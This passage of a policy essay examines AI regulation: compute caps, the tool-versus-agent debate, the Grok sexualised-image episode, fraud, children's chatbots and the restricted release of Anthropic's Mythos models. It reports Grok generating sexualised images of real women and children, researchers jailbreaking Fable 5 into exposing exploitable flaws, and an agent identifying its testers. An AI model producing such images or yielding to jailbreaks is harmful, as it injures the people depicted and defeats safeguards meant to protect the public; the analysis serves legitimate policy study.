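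The second cap limits a system's speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which by Aguirre's figures is roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The cap covers some of the extra calculation that reasoning models do after training, which the EU threshold doesn't count. His method of counting also accounts for distillation, because it includes the compute used to train the teacher. The student model described earlier would count as about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.6 × 10²⁴.

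Aguirre would build enforcement into the chips. The chips could report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their permission. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could start with them. Under this proposal, the United States would first ask companies to pause any larger training runs, then negotiate an agreement with China and others, overseen by an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

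He acknowledges that a cap would weaken as chips and training methods improved. For image recognition, he cites a finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same rate held for general-purpose models, a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent anyone from building such a model.

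Lower caps on training compute are harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements with caps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and concludes that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as caps get lower. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot, but 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks unremarkable from outside.

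At full speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, but just over a day to reach 10²⁴. Even the container would reach 10²⁴ in about four months. A cap of 10²⁷ is therefore much easier to enforce than a cap of 10²⁴, but as methods improve, it would allow more of the models it was meant to prevent.

### Whether tools stay tools

LessWrong's *Tool AI* recounts that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about dangerous AI. Karnofsky's 2012 text, part of which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another.

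Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some goal. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could nearly always choose which of the two a program does, so even an extremely capable AI could remain a tool.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that AI would remain a tool, partly for economic reasons. A person who checks every action slows the system down. If an AI takes one second to write an email and a clerk takes 30 seconds to check it, they can send about 116 emails an hour. Without the clerk, the AI could send 3,600. The faster the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the clerk. People may also contribute less as the AI improves. Gwern describes chess players who once improved on their programs' choices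 but later lost games through their own mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks.

Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to examine, how long to think and which experiment to try next. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached professional level at the board game Go by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself.

The second reason is a weaker objection to the Institute's scheme than the first, the economic argument. A program can choose what to study inside a computer and still need a person's approval before it sends an email or moves money, and the Institute's test for autonomy mainly concerns tasks and actions carried out without human oversight. The economic argument shows only that companies will want agents. Companies also want to save money on safety inspections, which is one reason for making inspections compulsory.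 The pressure to use agents would be hardest to resist where countries compete, as with military drones.

A further objection is that developers can't simply choose to make a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to solve harder problems also makes it more driven. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool looking for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, because it is the most effective resource its owner has. For example, if someone asks for the cheapest way to handle late deliveries, the AI might well suggest connecting it to the mailbox. The person can still refuse, but may have little reason to.

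*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more optimistic because it treats autonomy as a design choice. It describes five levels, each defined by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. The same model could work at any of these levels.

The essay proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent along with evidence about its behaviour, and the body would run its own tests. A certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's model or tools, or moved it to a new setting. For example, an email agent certified to ask before acting would need a new certificate if it gained the ability to make payments.

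The proposed test starts by giving the agent a task with no human help, then adds help until it succeeds. The results could make good design look like poor ability, since an agent may stop either because its developer made it ask for approval or because it is stuck. A better model could suddenly eliminate the stops caused by getting stuck. Approval also protects nobody if the user clicks "yes" without reading, a problem the essay does not resolve.

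### When the user adds the missing software

A short program can turn a chatbot into an agent. The program gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action, reports the result back and repeats. In Karnofsky's terms, the user has replaced the second step. Ready-made software for this already exists, including the open-source agent OpenClaw. When AISI ran OpenClaw in a closed test environment in 2026, the agent worked out the name of the organisation testing it.

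Aguirre would take into account what a system could easily become. His version of the autonomy test covers a system that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks, and a system counts as passive only if it remains so "even under modest modification". He would also have regulators assume that users will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model.

This wording prevents the evasion, but it also puts an expert-level chatbot in tier 3 if a short program could turn it into an agent. That would leave few leading models in tier 2. The rule would in effect become a capability threshold for models, and developers would get no credit for selling a product that waits for approval. Aguirre recognises the technical difficulty and suggests training models that have little ability to plan or that avoid answering questions about what to do, but both would be less useful even as tools.

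The Institute's wording keeps the distinction between chatbots and agents but makes it easier to evade. The wording could work well for commercial products. A company that sells a mailbox agent has customers and a bank account, so a regulator can make it meet the tier 3 duties even if another firm trained the model. A provider that hosts a model can also look for accounts that send requests at machine speed and ask the account holders what the requests are for, although many harmless products, such as translation services, send requests the same way. Neither measure would stop a fraudster who downloads an open-weight model and runs it with free agent software.

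## Abuse that harms individuals: sexual images, fraud and children's chatbots

A teenager can make a fake nude picture of a classmate, and a fraudster can make a video of a politician praising a bogus investment, without an agent or a leading model. Laws can target the people who make such material, the company whose software made it, the website that shows it or the bank that moves the victim's money, and the best choice depends on the harm.

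### The Grok images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to alter real photos of women and children by removing their clothes or posing them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

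The reporters ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the full set, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and put the share of sexualised images at 65 per cent, or about three million. Its figure also includes men and children, and counts pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images.

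The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, about one in 200. It then scaled this up to the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days to estimate a total of roughly 23,000, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages would add further uncertainty. None of these methods could establish which adults had consented.

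X first put the responsibility on its users. Its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January, X limited image-making on the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply, though fading interest may explain some of the fall. The following week, X said it would no longer let anyone ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. The first restriction came before any regulator had reached a decision, which suggests the company could have reduced the abuse whenever it chose.

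The changes were incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people) were still on the service.

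Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations in January. Ofcom, the British media regulator, can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. By mid-October, it had only reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented. In early December, the European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

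### Punishing the person who makes the picture

The DEFIANCE Act, an American bill, would make it a civil offence to create fake images of a real person nude or engaged in intimate activity. According to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent in January 2026, after an earlier version had passed the Senate but not become law. The bill puts no liability on AI companies.

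Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, supports this approach in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*. He points out that the bill applies however somebody made the picture, even if they drew it pixel by pixel in Microsoft Paint. He adds that users can often get around an image generator's refusals with cleverly worded requests or by retraining an open-weight model. A law on conduct still applies to those users.

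This remedy is hard to use because a victim has to find out who made the picture, sue them and hope that they can pay, which a 15-year-old classmate probably cannot. On X the requests were public, so a woman could see which account had asked Grok to undress her, but she would have no such trace if someone used a private app. The courts would also struggle with the volume. If only one in a thousand of the 1.8 million sexualised images from nine days on X led to a lawsuit, there would be 1,800 cases.

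xAI, which ran Grok itself, could also have refused the requests. Punishing users remains necessary for private copies, but it is a poor reason to leave a hosted service alone.

### Making platforms take pictures down

The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent. Removal helps victims who cannot identify who made the image, and it works regardless of the software used. Its main limit is that the image has already been public by the time it is removed.

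That limit matters a great deal because Grok made sexualised images so quickly, at about 190 a minute by Engadget's calculation. If X had removed each one exactly 24 hours after it appeared, about 270,000 would have been on view at any moment. Even with a one-hour limit, there would have been about 11,000. X's actual removals were much slower. Of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample, 29 per cent were still up on 15 January, and people with a direct link could still open images that X had removed.

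Platforms may also take down too much, because a platform that risks a penalty for leaving up an unlawful picture, but none for deleting a lawful one, will delete doubtful cases. Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes this objection to the NO FAKES Act, a broader American bill that would hold platforms liable for hosting unauthorised digital copies of anyone's voice or appearance. It expects games developers to restrict the faces and voices that players can choose. After somebody published a comic deepfake of a senator, she called for a right to have deepfakes removed, and Reason objects to that too.

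A good reason to limit fast removal to intimate images is that it reduces mistaken removals. A moderator can usually recognise a naked body, whereas judging whether a fake speech is satire or deception takes more context. Someone still has to decide whether the person in the picture agreed to it, however, and some mistakes will remain, so people whose posts are removed need a quick way to appeal.

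Regulators are also asking platforms to act before anyone complains. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

### Banning the tool

The EU has gone further by banning AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act and also delayed its rules for high-risk systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

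Nobody may market a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. For any other system, including a general-purpose one, the provider breaks the law only if both of these conditions hold:

- The system's design, training or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that would reliably prevent the material, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and "correct observed or reported misuse".

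*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation of which safeguards count as adequate. They should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and pictures, and detecting abusive accounts. If users find a way around the safeguards, the provider has to respond in a way that depends on how it released the system. For example, a company that hosts its model may have to track misuse.

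| Product or picture | Does the ban apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing strangers in photos | Yes | That is its intended purpose |
| A general chatbot that undresses real people on a plain request | Yes | The result is foreseeable and nothing prevents it |
| The same chatbot with up-to-date filters, which one user gets around | Probably not, if the provider then closes the gap | Its safeguards may still be adequate |
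| A realistic picture of a real woman in an ordinary bikini | No | It reveals no intimate parts |
| A cartoon of a naked politician | No | It is not realistic |
| A photo editor that brightens an existing nude picture | No | It exposes nothing new |

The exclusion of bikinis is significant because many of the pictures that caused the outcry in January showed women in swimwear or underwear. The ban would not have covered those pictures, although other laws might. The exclusion keeps the ban from covering ordinary fashion pictures and clothes try-on apps, but a provider could comply fully and still let strangers humiliate a woman in public.

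The ban also has little effect on private users, because its rule on use covers only deployers, and private users don't count as deployers. If any law applies to the teenager with the fake nude, it is therefore criminal law. According to the recitals, the ban does not prevent criminal prosecution in such cases.

The EU bans AI "nudification" apps, which undress people in photos. National authorities and the AI Office can fine violators up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Victims can complain to these regulators or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep people from finding the apps. This is sensible, because an app's maker may be anonymous or abroad, while app stores are few and easy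 to find. Social networks need the same attention. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, and argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok.

Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed a new ban. She argues that existing platform law already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its services. X had filed three annual risk reports. None mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users.

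She is right that another law achieves little if nobody enforces it. The new ban depends in part on the risk reports already required, because under its recitals officials examine those reports first when an AI system is part of a very large platform. If a company leaves its chatbot out of its report, officials have nothing to start from, though the AI Office can still open its own investigation. The ban does add a rule for small apps, since only very large platforms and search engines have to file risk reports.

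A threshold based on training compute would have covered xAI, whose Grok 4 was far above the EU's figure, but it would have done little about the sexual images. The duties it triggers concern dangers specific to the most capable models, which do not include digitally undressing someone in a photo. Mr. Deepfakes, a website for fake sexual images of real people, already held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A capability threshold would not have helped much either, because many image generators can make such images and testing for that ability would not distinguish Grok from a rival with better safeguards. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, says that earlier tools lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and place inside a large platform.

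The main free-speech objection to the ban is that providers will block lawful pictures to be safe. Suppose an image service receives a million requests a day, of which 5,000 are for banned material. Its filter catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest. It would stop 4,950 unlawful requests and 9,950 lawful ones, so about two-thirds of the refused requests would be lawful.

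The lawmakers reply in the recitals that the ban is narrow. It covers only realistic images of identifiable people, exempts images the person agreed to, and requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose systems. This argument is persuasive for sexual images. In the example, 99 per cent of lawful requests still succeed, and someone whose holiday photo the filter refuses loses far less than a woman whose colleagues see a fake nude of her. The same error rate would be much harder to defend in a filter for political satire.

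Checking whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material could itself be a crime, so the ban also makes an exception for legitimate tests of whether a system complies, where national law allows them.

### Fraud and impersonation

A nude picture can do harm as soon as somebody sees it, but a fraudster earns nothing from a video until a victim sends money, and several other companies are usually involved before then. For example, a fraudster makes a video in which a well-known politician claims to have got rich from an investment. He opens an advertising account, a social network shows the video, and viewers who click on it reach a fake website and enter their payment details.

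The European Commission has concentrated on the social network. On 3 December 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, including AI-made impersonations of public figures. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive advertisements that users saw billions of times. It does not estimate how much money people lost or what share of the advertisements used AI, so the case does not show how much fraud would remain if AI tools refused every dishonest request.

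The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, give users an easy way to report scams, train its reviewers and exchange warnings with banks. None of these measures depends on how the fraudster made the video. Advertiser checks would also stop a fraudster who hired an actor, and would help against fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk.

Banks and telephone companies have a similar advantage. Suppose a fraudster's video advertisement brings him 1,000 victims who each send €500. If one AI company refuses to make the video, he might get it elsewhere for €1,000 and still keep €499,000. If banks stop half of the payments, he loses €250,000, whichever model he used. A telephone company that blocks calls from forged numbers stops impostors who use those numbers, whether they speak with a cloned voice or their own.

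These measures also have drawbacks. A bank that holds unusual payments will delay some honest ones, and advertiser checks are a nuisance for small shops. The measures are also slow to put in place. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024, and Meta can still contest the findings before any decision. The maximum fine would be 6 per cent of Meta's worldwide turnover.

A rule on conduct can work against fake reviews even when the text doesn't show that they are fake. Ng explains that websites used to catch fake reviews partly by their similar wording, and that AI now makes this harder by rephrasing each one. The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews also covers related practices, such as buying positive reviews. Investigators can therefore look for the payment, or check whether the reviewer bought the product, without having to prove that a machine wrote the text.

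No capability threshold would identify the software behind most of this abuse, because a small model can easily rephrase a review, and a convincing investment video depends more on a famous face than on scientific reasoning. The most capable models could still make fraud worse by running whole campaigns as agents, and their providers can check their own records for this. A fraudster who loses his account can switch to a downloaded model, but he still needs a way to collect the money.

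### Chatbots and children

When a child uses a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, the harm can come from the conversation itself. A ban on abusive use does not help, because there may be no abuser. Lawmakers can place duties on the companies that run companion chatbots, as California did in SB 243, or bar children from using the chatbots.

The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, is stricter. According to Reason, it would ban chatbots that produce sexually explicit content for minors and forbid companies to offer minors any AI companion.

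The best-known evidence of harm comes from individual deaths. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after allegedly becoming obsessed with a companion chatbot from Character.AI. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT had given him instructions. Two cases cannot show how often chatbots harm children or how many lonely teenagers they have comforted. But the definition of a companion matters, because ChatGPT is a general assistant and a rule limited to products sold as companions could miss conversations like those alleged in Raine's case.

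Reason argues that nobody should judge a technology only by its harms, and notes that no sensible official wants to ban cars, even though more than 40,000 Americans die in crashes every year. The comparison is a fair argument against banning chatbots for everyone, but it has little bearing on age limits, because societies that accept cars still do not let ten-year-olds drive them.

To enforce an age limit, companies have to find out which users are children. Under the GUARD Act, they would have to freeze every existing account until the user proved their age, for example with a government ID or biometric data such as a face scan. If a chatbot had 50 million users, 5 million of them under 18, the company would have to check all 50 million, and nine adults would hand over personal data for every child it identified.

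The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that this could link every chatbot conversation to a verified identity. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and some would stop asking if their names were attached, so the objection concerns free speech as well as privacy. Identity data can also leak. AU10TIX, an identity-checking company used by TikTok, Uber and X, left personal information exposed for more than a year.

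Age checks could intrude less on privacy if a separate service checked a user's age, told the chatbot company only whether the person is an adult, and kept no copy of the document. The law would have to require deletion, because the AU10TIX case shows that hiring an outside company does not alone make data safe. Lawmakers could also limit age checks to companion chatbots and sexual content, and let people use a general assistant without them. That would protect more privacy, but it would again leave out cases like the one alleged against ChatGPT.

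Age checks are fairly easy to enforce on a company that regulators can reach. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced checks. Ofcom also found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X, and X changed its systems while the rest of the investigation continued. A regulator can test in an afternoon whether a site asks for proof of age, but it is much harder to judge whether a chatbot responds well to an unhappy child. Enforcing a legal duty to respond well will require evidence from many conversations.

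A compute threshold would do little to protect children from harmful chatbots. It might cover OpenAI, but the duties it triggers concern large-scale risks, and a company could meet them without changing how its chatbot talks to a 14-year-old. A capability threshold wouldn't help much either, because a companion chatbot can become important to a child without being especially capable. The risk depends on how the product behaves, such as whether it pretends to be in love with the user, and on who is using it.

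Age checks and access controls also protect only the children who use a service, so they do nothing for a child whose photo an adult has uploaded. Vergnolle found that X, in its risk reports, treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access.

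## Misuse that could harm many people: cyberattacks and biological weapons

A small model can make a fake nude picture or a scam advertisement. Attacks that could harm many people at once, such as shutting down a power network or releasing a dangerous virus, take rare skill, so the AI's capabilities matter much more. But defenders need the same skill. A hospital's security staff and a gang that wants to lock the hospital's files both look for weak points in its software, and a biologist working on a vaccine may ask many of the same questions as someone who wants to spread the disease. Companies and governments therefore have to decide who gets access to the most capable models and who vets those users.

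### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

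Anthropic held the model back because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. The first users were 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

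Although a company benefits from advertising a product as too powerful to sell, the flaws that Anthropic described were real enough for other organisations to fix them. The independent programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the case for the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Access then widened in steps, which Anthropic describes in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

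| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, became eligible once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The public got Fable 5, which is the same model as the new Mythos 5 but with strong safeguards. A few trusted partners got Mythos 5 itself |
| 12 June | Nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because of a government order |
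| 1 July | The public could use Fable 5 again, and some American organisations had Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Mythos 5.1 and other models |
| Late November | Vetted security staff and life scientists could use Mythos 5.2, and the public could use Fable 5.2 |

The price fell by about two-thirds over the same period, so vetting is now the main barrier for most security teams. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and programmers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At that point, roughly one in a thousand had them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

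### Refusals and filters

Anthropic trained Fable 5 itself to decline dangerous requests, and added classifiers, which are smaller AI programs that check requests and answers during the conversation. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so they block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as requests to find flaws in software, and many that are probably harmless. When they block something, an older, weaker model answers instead.

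These filters stop people who just ask for help with an attack. They can fail against a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. The filters also make the model refuse ordinary requests from honest programmers.

The government order of 12 June followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the report in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

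The 99 per cent figure covers a single known technique that Anthropic had specifically trained the classifier to catch, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch a new one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That test is more independent than a company's own, but its result was reported by Anthropic and without a score.

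Some jailbreaks matter much more than others. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond what existing tools already offer?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does an attacker still have to do?
- How easily could somebody else find it?

The Amazon finding would score low on the first question, since weaker models could do the same. A scale like this would help governments decide when to intervene, although companies that grade their own failures have a reason to be lenient.

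### Monitoring and closing accounts

A filter mostly judges one conversation, but a provider can look at everything an account does. The provider can therefore notice when an account asks about the security of 300 hospitals' login pages in one afternoon, even though a question about one hospital's page would be unremarkable.

Monitoring also makes filters more effective. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of harmful requests. Someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past it. If the provider closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5 per cent per account. An attack usually needs more than one answer, so the attacker's real chance of success would be lower.

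The provider has to keep records to do this, and Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. This is a burden for a bank or hospital that doesn't want another company to hold details of its weak points. Anthropic is building a system that would keep the records on the customer's own computers. In the meantime, it lets some customers opt out of retention.

Monitoring misses people who spread their work across several providers, since each company sees only its own part. Anthropic has promised to give officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. Such reports can show that criminals use AI and what they try to do with it, but not how common such misuse is, because a company can count only the abuse it catches.

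### Identity checks and tiered access

Closing an account achieves little if its owner can quickly open another. A provider can make this harder by asking for proof of identity, and it can then give people who pass stricter checks a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI already vets security researchers in this way. Anthropic has three tiers of access and prohibits extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data in all of them.

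| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID, plus registration details for an organisation | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Simulated attacks that the owner of the system has authorised | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional work, and background checks on staff | Two weeks, but longer at present |
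| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government | None |

The checks keep out anonymous criminals. They are less useful against a dishonest employee of an approved firm or a thief who takes over an employee's account, so Anthropic also requires secure logins and limits the number of users.

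Large companies can meet these requirements easily because they already have security certificates and named testing teams. A small testing firm can qualify through a professional accreditation or public credit for a recent discovery. Without either, it needs to have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Two capable programmers who started a business six months ago could fail to qualify, even though small clinics and town councils may be more likely to hire them than to hire a large consultancy. Foreign companies also depend on American officials for the highest tier.

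Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, which is normal for a software product but uncomfortable if a power company relies on the model to defend its network. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that public bodies define access tiers and the evidence each requires. Modest models for learning would be broadly available, even anonymously. More capable research models would require registration, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, with their access recorded. Published rules would give a rejected firm a basis for appeal, but regulators would need expertise that few of them have.

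### Patching software and screening DNA orders

Defences outside the AI model work whichever model an attacker uses. For software, the main defence is to fix flaws before anyone exploits them. By June, Anthropic's first partners, about 50 of them, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them.

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that people had used another Anthropic product to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that rate, fixing 10,000 would take about 14 weeks, though the two figures cover different software and some flaws are much harder to fix than others. CyberScoop also cited a report in which three security organisations concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

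Much of this work falls on volunteers, who maintain free software that large companies depend on. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a further $35 million in credits. Credits pay for AI use, but volunteers still have to read the reports and test the fixes, and a fix protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it.

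In biology, companies that make DNA to order can play a similar part. They can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and find out who the customer is before they ship anything. Someone with instructions would then have to pass a check to get the materials. This fails if some suppliers don't check, and it doesn't cover laboratories that print their own DNA, which is why Jeremy Howard wanted the law to secure benchtop DNA printers. The burden on legitimate researchers is mostly delay and paperwork.

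### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Mythos also changed American policy. President Trump had promised to keep government out of AI development, but on 2 June he signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gives officials a role in the release of the most capable models.

The order calls such a model a "covered frontier model". It told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities within 60 days and to set the score at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator. Unlike the EU's threshold, this one depends on what a model can do, so an efficient model trained with little compute could be covered. But outsiders cannot see the tests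 or the cutoff score.

Under the order, a developer can voluntarily ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The 30 days come before those partners receive it, so the public may wait longer. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days, and Trump withdrew it over concerns about competition with China.

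The order says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter say the order mentions no consequences for a company that does not take part.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and the public had no access for 19 days. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request.

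*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, concludes that the review is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. The order created no legal licence, but a developer that has watched a rival lose all the customers for its best model has a strong reason to agree to whatever officials request.

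Officials finalised the review's rules in August but did not publish them. People briefed on them told Axios that the rules cover only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). In September, Axios quoted a source who summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) says that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left and right wanted the rules published. The rules were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models they covered.

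The tests themselves can reasonably be kept secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to score below the threshold. It is much harder to justify secrecy about who reviews a model, how long they may take and how a company can object. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, gives the example of a president who secretly grants early access to his own party's campaign committee but not to its opponents. A published procedure would make such favouritism easier to detect and challenge in court, though it would not prevent it.

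### Whether AI helps novices with biology

The order's tests measure only cyber abilities. Companies largely make the decisions about biology themselves, and Anthropic runs a separate verification programme for life scientists. How strict such programmes should be depends on whether AI gives people a practical ability they did not already have.

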